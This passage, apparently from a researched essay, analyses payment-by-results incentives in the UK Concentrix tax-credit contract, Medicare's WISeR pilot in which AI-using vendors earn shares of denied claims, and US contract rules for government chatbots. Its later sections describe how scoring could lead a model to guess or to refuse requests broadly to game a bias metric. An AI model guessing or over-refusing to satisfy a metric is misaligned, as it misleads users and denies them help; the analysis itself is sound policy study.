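By the time a caseworker decided whether to stop an award, Concentrix had already paid most of its costs, which were for the data, the letters and the handling of any documents. Stopping the award cost little more, and the company earned nothing if it left the award alone. At that stage *k* was therefore close to zero, and a clawback alone gives a threshold of zero even if reviewers catch every mistake. However, the company also had to pay to handle challenges to its decisions, which acted as a small penalty.

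HMRC also tied commission to the quality of decisions. Each month it checked a random sample, at first at least 10 percent of decisions and later 500, and paid only for the share that met its standards. Suppose Concentrix changed 1,000 awards and the sample indicated that 900 of the decisions were accurate. HMRC would pay 90 percent of the commission, which equals full commission on the 900 and none on the rest. Wrongly changing one more award would leave the total unchanged, so the rule works like a clawback that recovers the commission on every wrong decision but adds no penalty.

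The standard also mainly tested procedure. A decision passed if Concentrix had sent the right letters, followed HMRC's guidance and reached the right result on the evidence it had. If a claimant's documents went missing in the post, stopping her award could count as accurate. Lodge told the Treasury Committee that quality scores since October 2015 had mostly been in the 90s. At the same hearing, HMRC reported that just over 90 percent of completed challenges to that year's renewal decisions had been decided in the claimant's favour. Both figures can be correct, because someone reviewing a challenge could see evidence that the caseworker had not.

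Until October 2015, the contract also set minimum "strike rates", the share of investigated cases in which Concentrix had to find an error. At renewal these were 8 percent for working hours, 25 percent for undeclared partners and 27 percent for childcare. A strike rate resembles precision, except that Concentrix's own decisions determined which cases counted as errors, so stopping more awards would raise the rate. Like the commission, the minimums gave Concentrix an incentive to find errors.

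The contract did include one real penalty, which let HMRC charge £240 for each case it had to rework because Concentrix had not followed its guidance. The National Audit Office lists the charge as "not applicable" rather than used. Its effect would have depended heavily on the commission. At termination, HMRC let Concentrix keep £6.9 million for overturned decisions. If that covers all 35,000 of them, each earned about £200 at the 11 percent rate and would have earned about £71 at 3.9 percent. If reviewers reverse half of all wrong decisions, HMRC charges £240 for each reversal and *k* is zero, the threshold is 0.54 at 3.9 percent and 0.09 at 11 percent. On these assumptions, nearly tripling the commission while leaving the charge at £240 would have removed most of the charge's deterrent effect.

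### Results

The National Audit Office traced what happened to the 948,000 cases that Concentrix selected for investigation between November 2014 and September 2016.

| Outcome | Cases (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Claimant confirmed entitlement, no change | 564,000 |
| Award amended or stopped after investigation | 108,000 |
| Award ended because the claimant did not renew | 94,000 |
| Unfinished and returned to HMRC | 181,000 |

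Concentrix stopped or amended awards in about 12 percent of the cases it investigated. Claimants asked for a formal review, called a mandatory reconsideration, of 42,000 of these decisions. Reviewers overturned 35,000 of them, or 32 percent of all the changes, so about 8 percent of investigations led to a change that stood. The company believed that claimants whose payments stopped and later resumed had typically gone without them for six to eight weeks.

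Concentrix met 104 of 242 monthly performance indicators in the contract's first 11 months. In July 2015, it answered 4.8 percent of calls within five minutes, against a target of 90 percent. HMRC deducted £3.5 million over the life of the contract, mostly for missing the quality standard, and paid £23.1 million in commission. Only £0.7 million of the deductions were for services such as answering phones and opening post. The revised contract capped these service deductions at 10 percent of commission, so once the company reached the cap, further unanswered calls would not have cost it anything.

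### How many wrong decisions went unchallenged

The strength of the clawback depends on *a*, the share of wrong decisions that reviewers reverse, which nobody measured. Jon Thompson, HMRC's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee that only about 8 percent of people in the 2016 renewals had asked for a review, and suggested that the other 92 percent of decisions were probably right. The 8 percent appears to be 26,000 requests divided by the 324,000 people who received letters, most of whom had lost nothing and so had nothing to challenge. Over the whole contract, 39 percent of people whose awards Concentrix had changed asked for a review.

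That leaves 66,000 changes that nobody challenged. If all of them were right, reviewers reversed almost every wrong decision, but if a quarter were wrong, reviewers reversed only about two-thirds. The clawback would have been a weak deterrent in either case, but how many were wrong matters a great deal to the families concerned. Some may have accepted that they had made a mistake, and others may not have understood what evidence to send. According to Tax Adviser's *Tax credit compliance processes*, the Work and Pensions Committee urged HMRC to review every decision from summer 2016 that claimants had not already appealed.

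Concentrix could also influence *a* directly, because for most of the contract it reviewed its own decisions and would lose the commission on each one it overturned. The Social Security Advisory Committee, an official body, warned in July 2016 that this gave the company's staff an incentive not to overturn decisions. Claimants could then appeal to a tribunal, but only 795 did. Of the 601 appeals that had finished by December 2016, 80 percent succeeded.

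Challenges succeeded more often after HMRC took over the reviews in September 2016. HMRC had earlier put the success rate at 73 percent for the contract up to that month, compared with just over 90 percent for the 2016 renewals. Concentrix may have been reluctant to reverse its own decisions, but the increase is weak evidence of this. Many of the later challenges came from people whose documents nobody had read or who couldn't get through by phone, and their cases may have been easy to put right.

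### How far commission explains the failures

Thompson thought the payment terms were at least partly to blame. He told the Public Accounts Committee that the contract gave people an incentive "to do things which they otherwise might not do", though he did not question the company's integrity. The figures for the two renewal seasons also look suspicious. Reviewers overturned roughly one in seven of the changes made at renewal in 2015, under the lower commission, and about half in 2016, after the rate rose to 11 percent.

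The higher rate is probably not the main reason for this increase. The contract had a clawback and almost no penalty, so the vendor's threshold was already close to zero at the 3.9 percent rate, and raising the rate could hardly lower it. Phone lines also broke down in August 2016, and newspapers, MPs and Facebook groups made many more claimants aware that they could challenge a decision. No published evidence shows that Concentrix lowered a data-matching threshold when the rate changed.

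The 2013 pilot is better evidence against blaming commission alone. Transactis earned a fixed fee, yet three in ten of its decisions fell short of HMRC's standard and claimants struggled to reach it by phone. HMRC designed the process that both companies followed, including the rule that a renewal claimant who sent no evidence could lose the award. HMRC told MPs that successful challenges were common in this kind of work even when its own staff did it. Its overall figure was 43 percent, but that covers many other types of decision. A figure for only HMRC's own checks on partners, hours and childcare would be more useful.

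Concentrix's record is also hard to reconcile with a rush to stop awards. It planned to close 30,000 cases a week at the height of the 2016 season but averaged 6,200 between May and July, and it left 181,000 unfinished. In both years it changed fewer awards at renewal than planned. Cassidy read MPs an email in which HMRC said it would "expect a higher return than you're forecasting" from the same cases. The pressure to find more errors therefore came from HMRC as well as from the commission.

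Poor call handling explains much of what happened in August 2016. At the start of the month, Concentrix had 103,000 cases in which claimants had sent evidence and waited more than 30 days for the company to deal with it. HMRC's system then ended 45,508 awards in little over a week because claimants had not renewed them. Concentrix had expected about half that number. An IT failure also locked its staff out of claimants' records for 26 hours. In the week of 15 August, Concentrix received 48,000 calls, six times its forecast, and failed to answer 19,000.

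Responsibility is still disputed. Concentrix blamed HMRC for ending the awards so quickly, because in 2015 HMRC had spread a similar number over six weeks at the company's request. HMRC replied that one week was its normal practice and that Concentrix had not asked for an exception. The National Audit Office found that fewer people would have lost their awards if Concentrix had kept up with its casework. It also found that call-centre staffing peaked at the equivalent of 146 full-time workers, compared with the 189 planned. Cassidy objected that the figure of 146 counted only time spent talking, and said the company had supplied 579 staff in August instead of the 509 it had promised. An audit office official accepted that the two staffing figures were on slightly different bases.

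Whatever the right staffing figure was, the contract gave Concentrix a financial reason to spend too little on answering calls, because it earned commission on savings while calls only cost it money. This fits multitask theory, but the company's losses would also have put pressure on its call-centre budget.

Concentrix suspected the wrong people partly because of faulty data. Credit records can link an address to a former tenant long after that person has left. To reduce false positives, the company sensibly removed 275,000 cases in which records showed that someone had been single for at least 12 months. But this could not protect someone who had recently fled a violent partner, as the MP Helen Goodman pointed out to HMRC. Neither HMRC nor Concentrix published how often the matches were wrong, so the share of mistaken decisions that came from bad data is unknown.

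A bad match did not always cost the claimant money. In 564,000 cases the claimant confirmed the claim and nothing changed, though claimants still had to gather documents and wait for a decision. Much of the damage came from the company treating a missing reply as grounds to stop payment when it was often failing to answer its phones or open its post.

### Less money than anyone expected

Under the contract, Concentrix was to examine 5.5 million awards and identify about two million that HMRC expected to contain fraud or error (MoneySavingExpert, 2016). HMRC had forecast savings of £1.03 billion but later estimated them at £223 million, or £193 million after subtracting £30 million for other work that its staff gave up to finish Concentrix's cases.

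Concentrix argued that there was less fraud and error to find than HMRC had told it to expect. The timing supports this, since HMRC's losses had already fallen to 4.7 percent in 2013–14, below the 5.5 percent target, before Concentrix opened its first case. HMRC blamed the late start and the small number of cases worked, an explanation that also has some support. Savings were about £235 per award investigated, against the roughly £270 implied by the forecast if Concentrix had worked the full 1.5 million awards a year. The main shortfall was in the number of investigations. There were fewer than a million by September 2016 instead of nearly three million. But if there was less error in the system, fewer cases would have been worth investigating.

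The commission itself discouraged Concentrix from opening more cases. On average savings of £235 a case, it earned about £9 at the 3.9 percent rate and only about £26 even at 11 percent. The company said it lost £20.5 million on the contract. Adding this to the £32.5 million it received from HMRC suggests total costs of about £53 million, or £56 a case, including setup. Once Concentrix had opened a case, however, the commission rewarded it for stopping the award.

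HMRC raised Concentrix's commission rate even though the company was missing most of its targets. At 3.9 percent, savings of £223 million would have earned Concentrix less than £9 million over the whole contract. Thompson defended the increase, which HMRC gave in return for clearer planning and new performance penalties, as an attempt to make the contract work. Concentrix was supposed to carry the financial risk, but HMRC took some of it back when the company began to lose money.

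In October 2016, Cassidy told MPs that Concentrix would not be paid for decisions that reviewers had overturned. A month later, HMRC and Concentrix agreed to end the contract, and HMRC let the company keep the £6.9 million, almost twice the total it had deducted for poor performance. HMRC wanted a quick, negotiated exit because declaring a breach could have led to long litigation. The clawback therefore never took effect for many of the overturned decisions.

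Thompson told MPs that spending £32 million to save £193 million would look like value for money to a finance minister, but that claimants' experience had been "terrible". The savings figure excludes what families lost while their payments stopped, and it includes savings from wrong decisions that nobody challenged. HMRC had paid £86,815 in compensation by mid-December 2016, less than £3 for each decision overturned.

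HMRC decided not to hire another contractor for the work. Concentrix maintained that private companies could do it well and that any other supplier would have fared as badly under this contract. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee found that HMRC lacked the commercial skills to run payment by results (Dunton, 2017, *HMRC ‘woefully ill equipped’ for Concentrix deal, MPs say*). HMRC took on 243 Concentrix staff, most of whom kept checking tax-credit claims without a commission.

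## AI companies paid a share of the Medicare spending they avert

In a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, six companies that use AI decide whether Medicare should cover certain treatments, and they earn a share of the spending they avert. The pilot began on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington state. The arrangement is similar to the commission HMRC paid on tax-credit checks until 2016. Legally, the pilot is a test of a new payment method and not an ordinary purchase, but CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, acts as the buyer and the companies as vendors.

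Medicare insures Americans who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service they provide. Private insurers widely use prior authorization, in which a doctor asks the insurer whether it will cover a treatment before providing it. Traditional Medicare had required this for only a short list of services, such as some outpatient procedures and regular non-emergency ambulance trips.

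WISeR adds 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI*, a report by Senator Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, lists the services, which include steroid injections in the spine, fusion of bones in the neck, "clean-out" surgery for arthritic knees, skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal, and implanted nerve stimulators for problems such as sleep apnea and incontinence.

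CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) justifies the model by citing estimates that waste makes up a quarter of all US health spending and that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. The old system already had a financial bias, because paying doctors for each service gives them a reason to provide more.

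Prior authorization helped cut Medicare's spending on a group of outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, from $51 million to $35 million per half-year between late 2019 and late 2023. An evaluation of the ambulance scheme found no harm to patients' care. But Medicare's regional contractors carried out the reviews in these earlier schemes, and CMS pays them for the cost of reviewing. Like HMRC's fixed-fee trial with Transactis, the schemes are a poor guide to how companies behave when they earn a share of the savings.

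### From request to decision

Each company covers one state: Cohere Health has Texas, Genzeon has New Jersey, Humata Health has Oklahoma, Innovaccer has Ohio, Virtix Health has Washington and Zyter has Arizona. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor who wants approval sends the company the patient's records, and the company should normally answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient.

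A doctor can also treat the patient first and bill Medicare afterwards. The regional contractor then holds the claim while the company asks for records, which the doctor has 45 days to supply. If none arrive, the contractor denies the claim. The payment rules do not specify whether the company earns anything from such a denial. This gap is important because unanswered letters did so much damage in the tax-credit case.

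CMS lets the companies choose their technology. It expects them to use tools such as machine learning to help check whether a patient's records meet Medicare's existing coverage rules, and it cites an estimate that AI could automate 50 to 75 percent of the manual work. CMS also calls the evidence for such technology "nascent". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, notes that little is known about the systems, including their training data (EFF). Without those details, outsiders cannot tell what labels or thresholds the companies use.

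A licensed clinician must review every refusal and confirm that the request fails Medicare's rules. The guide does not require this for approvals, so a company may let its software approve advance requests on its own. Refusing an advance request therefore takes more staff time than approving it, which slightly offsets the payment incentive to refuse. Claims for treatment already given must all be reviewed by a clinician.

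### The payment formula

For each refusal of an advance request that stands, CMS pays the company

payment = *B* × (1 − *D*) × 0.25 × *Q*

*B* is the regional benchmark, the average amount Medicare recently paid in that state for a visit that included the service. It excludes the patient's share of the bill but usually includes other services billed for the same day. *D* is a discount for savings that Medicare was already making, equal to the share of 2025 claims for the service that its contractors denied as medically unnecessary. The contractors checked only a small percentage of claims before paying, so *D* is probably low for most services. *Q* is a multiplier based on a quality score, which CMS calculates from measures such as accuracy and speed.

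If a service has a benchmark of $10,000 and no discount, a refusal earns $2,500, or $2,250 at the worst quality score.

| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment per refusal | Refusals needed to earn $2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $2,500 | 1,000 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $2,375 | 1,053 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $2,250 | 1,112 |

A company could therefore make up for the worst multiplier with about 11 percent more paid refusals, for example by refusing about 22 percent of requests instead of 20 percent. Once its score falls below 60, further mistakes do not reduce the multiplier, as with ShotSpotter's flat credit to New York.

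The official guide sets the companies' share at 25 percent for every service and state. Some press reports put it at 10 to 20 percent. Courthouse News, for example, reports "as much as 20%". CMS changed the payment method in December 2025, days before the pilot began, so the lower figures may come from an earlier version.

When a company denies a claim for treatment already given, it earns 25 percent of the amount Medicare would have paid, with the same two adjustments.

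The formula counts the whole benchmark as savings, even if Medicare then pays for a different treatment for the patient. If the refused service has a benchmark of $10,000 and the alternative costs $8,000, Medicare saves $2,000 but pays the company $2,500. In this example, any alternative costing more than $7,500 would leave Medicare worse off. This could happen often, because CMS requires the companies to suggest suitable alternatives when they refuse a request.

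The formula also leaves out some real savings. A dishonest clinic that stops billing for skin substitutes because it expects a review saves Medicare money but earns the company nothing. In Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*, Representative Greg Landsman predicts that some honest doctors will also stop providing the care for fear of denied claims. The company earns nothing from that either, so it has no financial reason to frighten doctors away.

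### When a refusal is reversed

A company loses its payment for a rejected request if it approves the same doctor's resubmission within 120 days, or if someone successfully appeals after Medicare denies the claim. CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter before it settles the final amount, although it may advance half of the expected total sooner. It takes back any payment that a later appeal cancels.

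The tax-credit contract showed that a clawback without a penalty is a weak deterrent. CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that the companies still have a reason to decide correctly the first time, because they pay for every further review themselves. That cost acts as a small penalty, and its strength depends on the price of the treatment.

Suppose the company pays $50 for a clinician to check a refusal and $100 to review a resubmitted request. If doctors resubmit only wrongly refused requests, the earlier formula gives the minimum probability that a refusal is correct for it to be profitable.

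| Benchmark | Payment per refusal | Threshold if half of wrong refusals are reversed | If 90% are reversed | If all are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $100 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| $2,000 | $500 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| $10,000 | $2,500 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

These costs are invented, and the table leaves out audits and the quality score. It suggests that CMS's argument holds for cheap services but fails for expensive ones. If AI made the reviews cheaper, the thresholds would fall further. Thresholds above zero would rise somewhat if doctors also resubmitted requests that the company had rightly refused, because those refusals would then add review costs.

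The company partly controls what share of its wrong refusals get reversed, as Concentrix did when it reviewed its own decisions. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a specialist, but that specialist works for the company, and the company makes the new decision. To appeal to anyone else, the doctor must first provide the treatment, submit a claim and have Medicare deny it. If the doctor won't take that risk, the patient goes untreated and the company keeps its payment.

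Cantwell describes the case of Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington who needed a spinal injection for severe back pain. Virtix refused the request on March 4, 2026. Edgerly cancelled an anniversary cruise and tried to pay for the injection himself, but was turned down. The request was approved on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first application. Under the payment rules, Virtix would have lost its payment for the refusal but would have owed nothing for the delay.

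CMS also says that a company can receive only one payment per patient for a given service. Under the guide, however, a request counts as new if it comes from a different doctor or is made 120 days or more after the first decision. By that wording, a company could earn a second payment for refusing the same patient again, or keep the first payment even if another doctor's request succeeded. These cases may be rare, but CMS could prevent them by tracking the patient instead of the request.

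The payment rules are also ambiguous about incomplete paperwork. If a request lacks basic information, such as a valid Medicare number, the company dismisses it and earns nothing. But the company may also refuse a request for "technical errors" or insufficient documents, and the guide does not rule out payment for such a refusal if the request has the essential billing details. When an incomplete request could fall into either category, the company has a financial reason to refuse it rather than dismiss it. A doctor can undo the refusal by sending the missing page, but a busy clinic may not send it.

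### Clinicians, audits and exemptions

The clinicians who confirm the refusals work for the companies, according to a CMS fact sheet. The guide sets no minimum time for their review and does not say whether they may see the software's recommendation first. Innovaccer says that appropriately licensed clinicians will determine all of its refusals. Whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes depends on how closely they check, which researchers have studied a good deal in other settings.

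CMS also audits the companies' decisions against Medicare's coverage rules. The results count towards the quality score, which can reduce payments by at most 10 percent. Audits are a much stronger safeguard if CMS uses them to demand a corrective plan, withhold payments or remove a company from the pilot. A removed company would lose all its future income from WISeR, far more than it could gain from a few extra refusals.

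The threat is credible because CMS had many applicants to choose from, with 66 companies listed in EFF's index of the released records. Replacing a selected company would still be disruptive, since the new one would have to connect to Medicare's systems and learn the rules while patients waited.

Doctors can earn an exemption from review by submitting at least ten requests in an assessment period and having at least 90 percent of them approved. The companies may accept a lower approval rate but may not demand a higher one. The first exemptions were due to take effect in July 2026, and each lasts at least a year. The exemptions should spare careful doctors much of the paperwork and focus reviews on the others.

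But the companies' own decisions determine who qualifies for an exemption from review. Suppose a surgeon makes 100 requests a year for a $10,000 service, and the company earns $25,000 by refusing ten of them. If each review costs $50, exempting the surgeon would save the company $5,000 in reviews but forfeit the $25,000, for a net loss of $20,000. The company could avoid this loss by refusing one more request, which would lower the surgeon's approval rate to 89 percent, too low for an exemption. For a $400 service, the ten refusals would earn only $1,000, less than the reviews cost, so the company would do better to exempt the surgeon.

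### The first months

CMS's early letters to the companies became public in October 2026, when EFF released over 800 pages of records. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduces the records. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson) describes the letters, which CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March.

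| Company | Date in 2026 | What CMS complained of |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | February 6 | 459 cases without a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | February 20 | Online portal still not working after its deadline had moved from January 5 to February 5 |
| Zyter (Arizona) | February 27 | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix (Washington) | March 17 | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" |

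Genzeon took "full responsibility" and told CMS it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a late and hurried start and said its technical problems had not affected clinical reviews. The released records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. CMS threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer if the company missed the deadlines for a corrective plan. CMS also required a corrective plan from Virtix because it had failed to decide requests within 72 hours, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026).

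Most of these failures are poor evidence that the payment formula distorted decisions. Companies earn nothing from a request waiting in a queue, so the formula gives them no direct reason to let a backlog build. They have a reason to spend little on staff, though, as Concentrix did on its call centre. The pilot also started only six months after CMS announced it, and doctors and at least one of the companies had warned that this was too soon.

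About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready (EFF). This plan counts against the simplest version of the incentive argument, because a company interested only in payments for refusals would have looked for another way to start. Doctors in Ohio nevertheless complained of long waits. One wrote of three patients crying at the bedside because no answer had come about a procedure to repair spinal fractures.

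Some doctors in Arizona obtained Zyter's approval but still went unpaid because of a billing mismatch, PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports. This again looks like a fault in connecting two systems, and Zyter earned nothing from it.

Patients' waiting times are best documented in Washington. The state's hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April 2026 and found that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. At the University of Washington's hospitals, replies took 15 to 20 days on average, even for urgent requests, and almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections. Hospitals lose income when companies refuse or delay treatment, and Cantwell, who published the results, opposes the pilot. But CMS itself found that Virtix was missing its deadlines, and the released records include a request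 that went unanswered for 83 days.

Delays also affected patients who eventually got approval. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. When he arrived in February 2026, he learned that he now needed approval. He had to return about a month later, and the two trips took ten hours in total.

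The refusal figures are more suggestive. According to EFF, two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved.

### What a refusal rate leaves open

A refusal rate above 50 percent could mean that Virtix was turning away patients who qualified for treatment, or that many of the requests did not meet Medicare's rules. A company that refuses 500 of 1,000 requests has the same refusal rate whether 450 of those refusals are correct, for a precision of 90 percent, or only 100 are, for a precision of 20 percent. A low rate does not show that a company reviews requests well either, since a company that approved everything would catch no waste.

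Many refusals could be expected at the start even if the reviews were fair, because CMS chose these services on suspicion of misuse and doctors were still learning which documents to send. The figures also count requests, so a patient whose doctor submitted three requests may be counted three times. However, Washington hospitals reported in the survey that refusals often conflicted with the clinical criteria and lacked a clear explanation, and CMS was concerned enough to question Virtix about its pattern of refusals.

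The share of refusals that companies later reverse would help measure how often refusals are wrong, but it would miss patients whose doctors gave up and include refusals that were correct given the documents first submitted. For a better check, independent clinicians could decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the company's decision. With 400 refusals in the sample, they could estimate the share that was wrong to within about 5 percentage points. They should check approvals too, or a company could look accurate by refusing only the most obvious cases.

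CMS may already have much of this evidence from its audits. In June 2026, Democratic lawmakers asked when it would release the audits and the number of refusals the companies had reversed after doctors asked to discuss them (Healthcare Dive). Until CMS publishes such results, outsiders cannot tell whether Virtix's refusals were mostly right.

A high error rate alone would not show that the payment terms caused the errors, because hurried reviewers and poor software can also cause them. If the payment terms do contribute, wrong refusals should be more common for expensive services than for cheap ones that are equally hard to judge. An unusually large number of doctors with approval rates just below 90 percent would suggest that companies were trying to avoid granting exemptions. CMS could also give the same files to its regional contractors, whose pay does not depend on refusals, and compare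 the decisions.

### Congress and the pilot's future

CMS announced the pilot in a notice that it never submitted to Congress. Its parent department, Health and Human Services, argued that the notice was only guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, rejected that argument in its May 12 decision, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). It concluded that the notice was a rule, which CMS should have sent to Congress before it took effect.

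The GAO reasoned in part that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for these claims from the regional contractors to the companies (decision printed in the Congressional Record, 2026). The contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but they must follow the companies' findings. The GAO did not examine whether the companies' decisions were right, or whether paying them a share of averted spending was a good idea.

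The decision let opponents use the Congressional Review Act, under which Congress can pass a resolution to cancel a rule. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed such a resolution, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking it up. A House bill, the Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act, would stop CMS from testing WISeR or any other model that brings prior authorization into traditional Medicare.

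The WISeR pilot has opponents in both parties. In June 2026, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would bar federal spending on WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left the pilot running.

That law expires on December 11, 2026, which does not itself repeal WISeR but gives opponents another chance to include the ban in the next spending bill. If they fail, Democrats could try again after they take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027. A ban inside a spending bill may have a better chance than a separate repeal, because a president who wanted to save the pilot would have to veto the whole bill.

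If Congress does nothing, CMS can continue the pilot until the end of 2031 and may add companies, regions and services. In April 2026, it delayed prior authorization for two further services, deep brain stimulation and a procedure for spinal narrowing, to allow more time to prepare (Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*). An internal planning document from June 2025 also lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. For these services, a wrong refusal or a delay of several weeks could do far more harm than for most services now in the pilot. Many are also expensive enough that a clawback would do little to discourage wrong refusals.

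## Contract terms that dictate how general-purpose models behave

Medicare pays its WISeR vendors for their decisions on one task. Governments usually pay for general-purpose chatbots and agents by subscription or usage, so the vendor earns much the same whatever the model answers. Since 2025, the US government has tried to influence these models through contract terms about how they should answer and what their makers may forbid. Vendors sell the same models to businesses and the public, so these terms could also affect people outside the contract.

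### From a clause to a model's answers

Suppose the benefits agency buys a chatbot to answer questions from staff and draft letters to claimants. If a contract term calls for different behaviour, the vendor can respond in five ways.

| Route | What the vendor does | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Edits the written instructions that the model receives before each conversation | Usually one buyer |
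| Usage policy | Changes what the contract lets the buyer do with the model | One buyer |
| Refusals | Switches off filters, or retrains the model to decline different requests | One buyer for filters, possibly everyone for retraining |
| Government version | Builds or configures a separate model | Government users |
| Common model | Changes the model that underlies all its products | Every customer |

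According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic relies on training, a usage policy, and safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene for the commercial version of its Claude models. Since March 2025, the US defence department has used a separate version called Claude Gov. Its monitoring software scores prompts for risk but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The department's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing that policy, so the court called it "a purely contractual limit".

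When a contract clause specifies a result but not how to achieve it, the vendor can choose the cheapest method. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government contract is worth $10 million a year to a vendor, and maintaining a separate version of the model for the government would cost $4 million a year. If changing the model that all its customers use would lose the vendor only $1 million of other business, it will change that model and make $9 million instead of $6 million. If the change would lose it $6 million, it will build the separate version. This suggests that one buyer's terms are most likely to reach other customers when those customers would not notice the change or would not mind it much.

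### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) developed according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order cites as failures an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, and a chatbot that put avoiding misgendering ahead of stopping a nuclear apocalypse.

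The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, with a large exception for judgments that the user prompts or can readily find out about. The order therefore lets vendors comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Editing or publishing a system prompt takes little work and doesn't change the shared model. The truth-seeking principle has no such exception. A vendor whose model often gets facts wrong might have to retrain it or connect it to reliable sources, although the order leaves the method open.

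The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, requires every new contract for an LLM to address both principles. Under the memo, agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable, before extending them at the latest.

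| Agencies must ask the vendor for | Agencies may also ask for |
|---|---|
| Its acceptable use policy | System prompts, especially on disputed questions |
| A summary of the model, system or training data | The kinds of output that its filters block |
| User guides and similar help | Results and methods of its own bias tests |
| A way to report answers that break the principles | Changes it made to satisfy other governments' rules |

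Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They can also adapt the principles to the job. The memo says that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

The memo directs agencies to make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. If an agency terminates the contract after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem, the order requires the vendor to pay the cost of removing its model. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

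### Measuring truth and neutrality

Part of truth-seeking is measurable. An agency can ask a model thousands of questions with settled answers and count how many it gets right. But a plain count of right answers works against the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty, because a guess may score and "I don't know" never does. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an admission of uncertainty earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *x* points. A model that is right with probability *p* gains by answering whenever

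*p* > *x* / (1 + *x*)

If a contract scores a model's answers without penalising wrong ones, the vendor would train the model to guess every time. An agency that wants the model to admit uncertainty therefore has to penalise wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and declining to answer scores zero, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. Questions that experts still dispute are harder to score, because someone must first decide which ones are disputed.

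The memo mentions testing for neutrality with pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model to argue for a tax cut and then against it, and compare how often it refuses to argue each side.

| Model | Refuses left-leaning requests | Refuses right-leaning requests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| B | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

A vendor scored only on the gap would prefer model B, which treats both sides equally but often refuses to help. Scoring the overall refusal rate as well would remove that incentive. The gap is also easy to misread in a small test. With 200 requests on each side, model A's gap has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so it could be due to chance. With 2,000 on each side, the margin falls to about 1.1 points. Agencies can run tests of that size automatically, so sample size is not the main obstacle.

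The two principles can also conflict. A model that argues equally well that vaccines cause autism and that they do not is balanced, but it is not putting accuracy first. Choosing which pairs of opposing claims should be treated with balance is partly a political decision. Some of the order's examples are simple to check, such as whether a picture of the Founding Fathers gets their race right. But the order also counts the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI. A model might cite research on discrimination when asked why two groups have different mortgage approval rates, and graders could easily disagree about whether it was reporting evidence or promoting an ideology.

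Even a reliable gap would not prove a breach, because the neutrality principle forbids only intentional bias by developers, and a model can pick up a political slant from its training text without anyone intending it. Instructions in a system prompt are better evidence of intent, so disclosing them is more useful for enforcing the principle than a score would be.

M-26-04 sets no pass mark for either principle, and the bias tests it mentions are the vendor's own. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

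### The General Services Administration's clause

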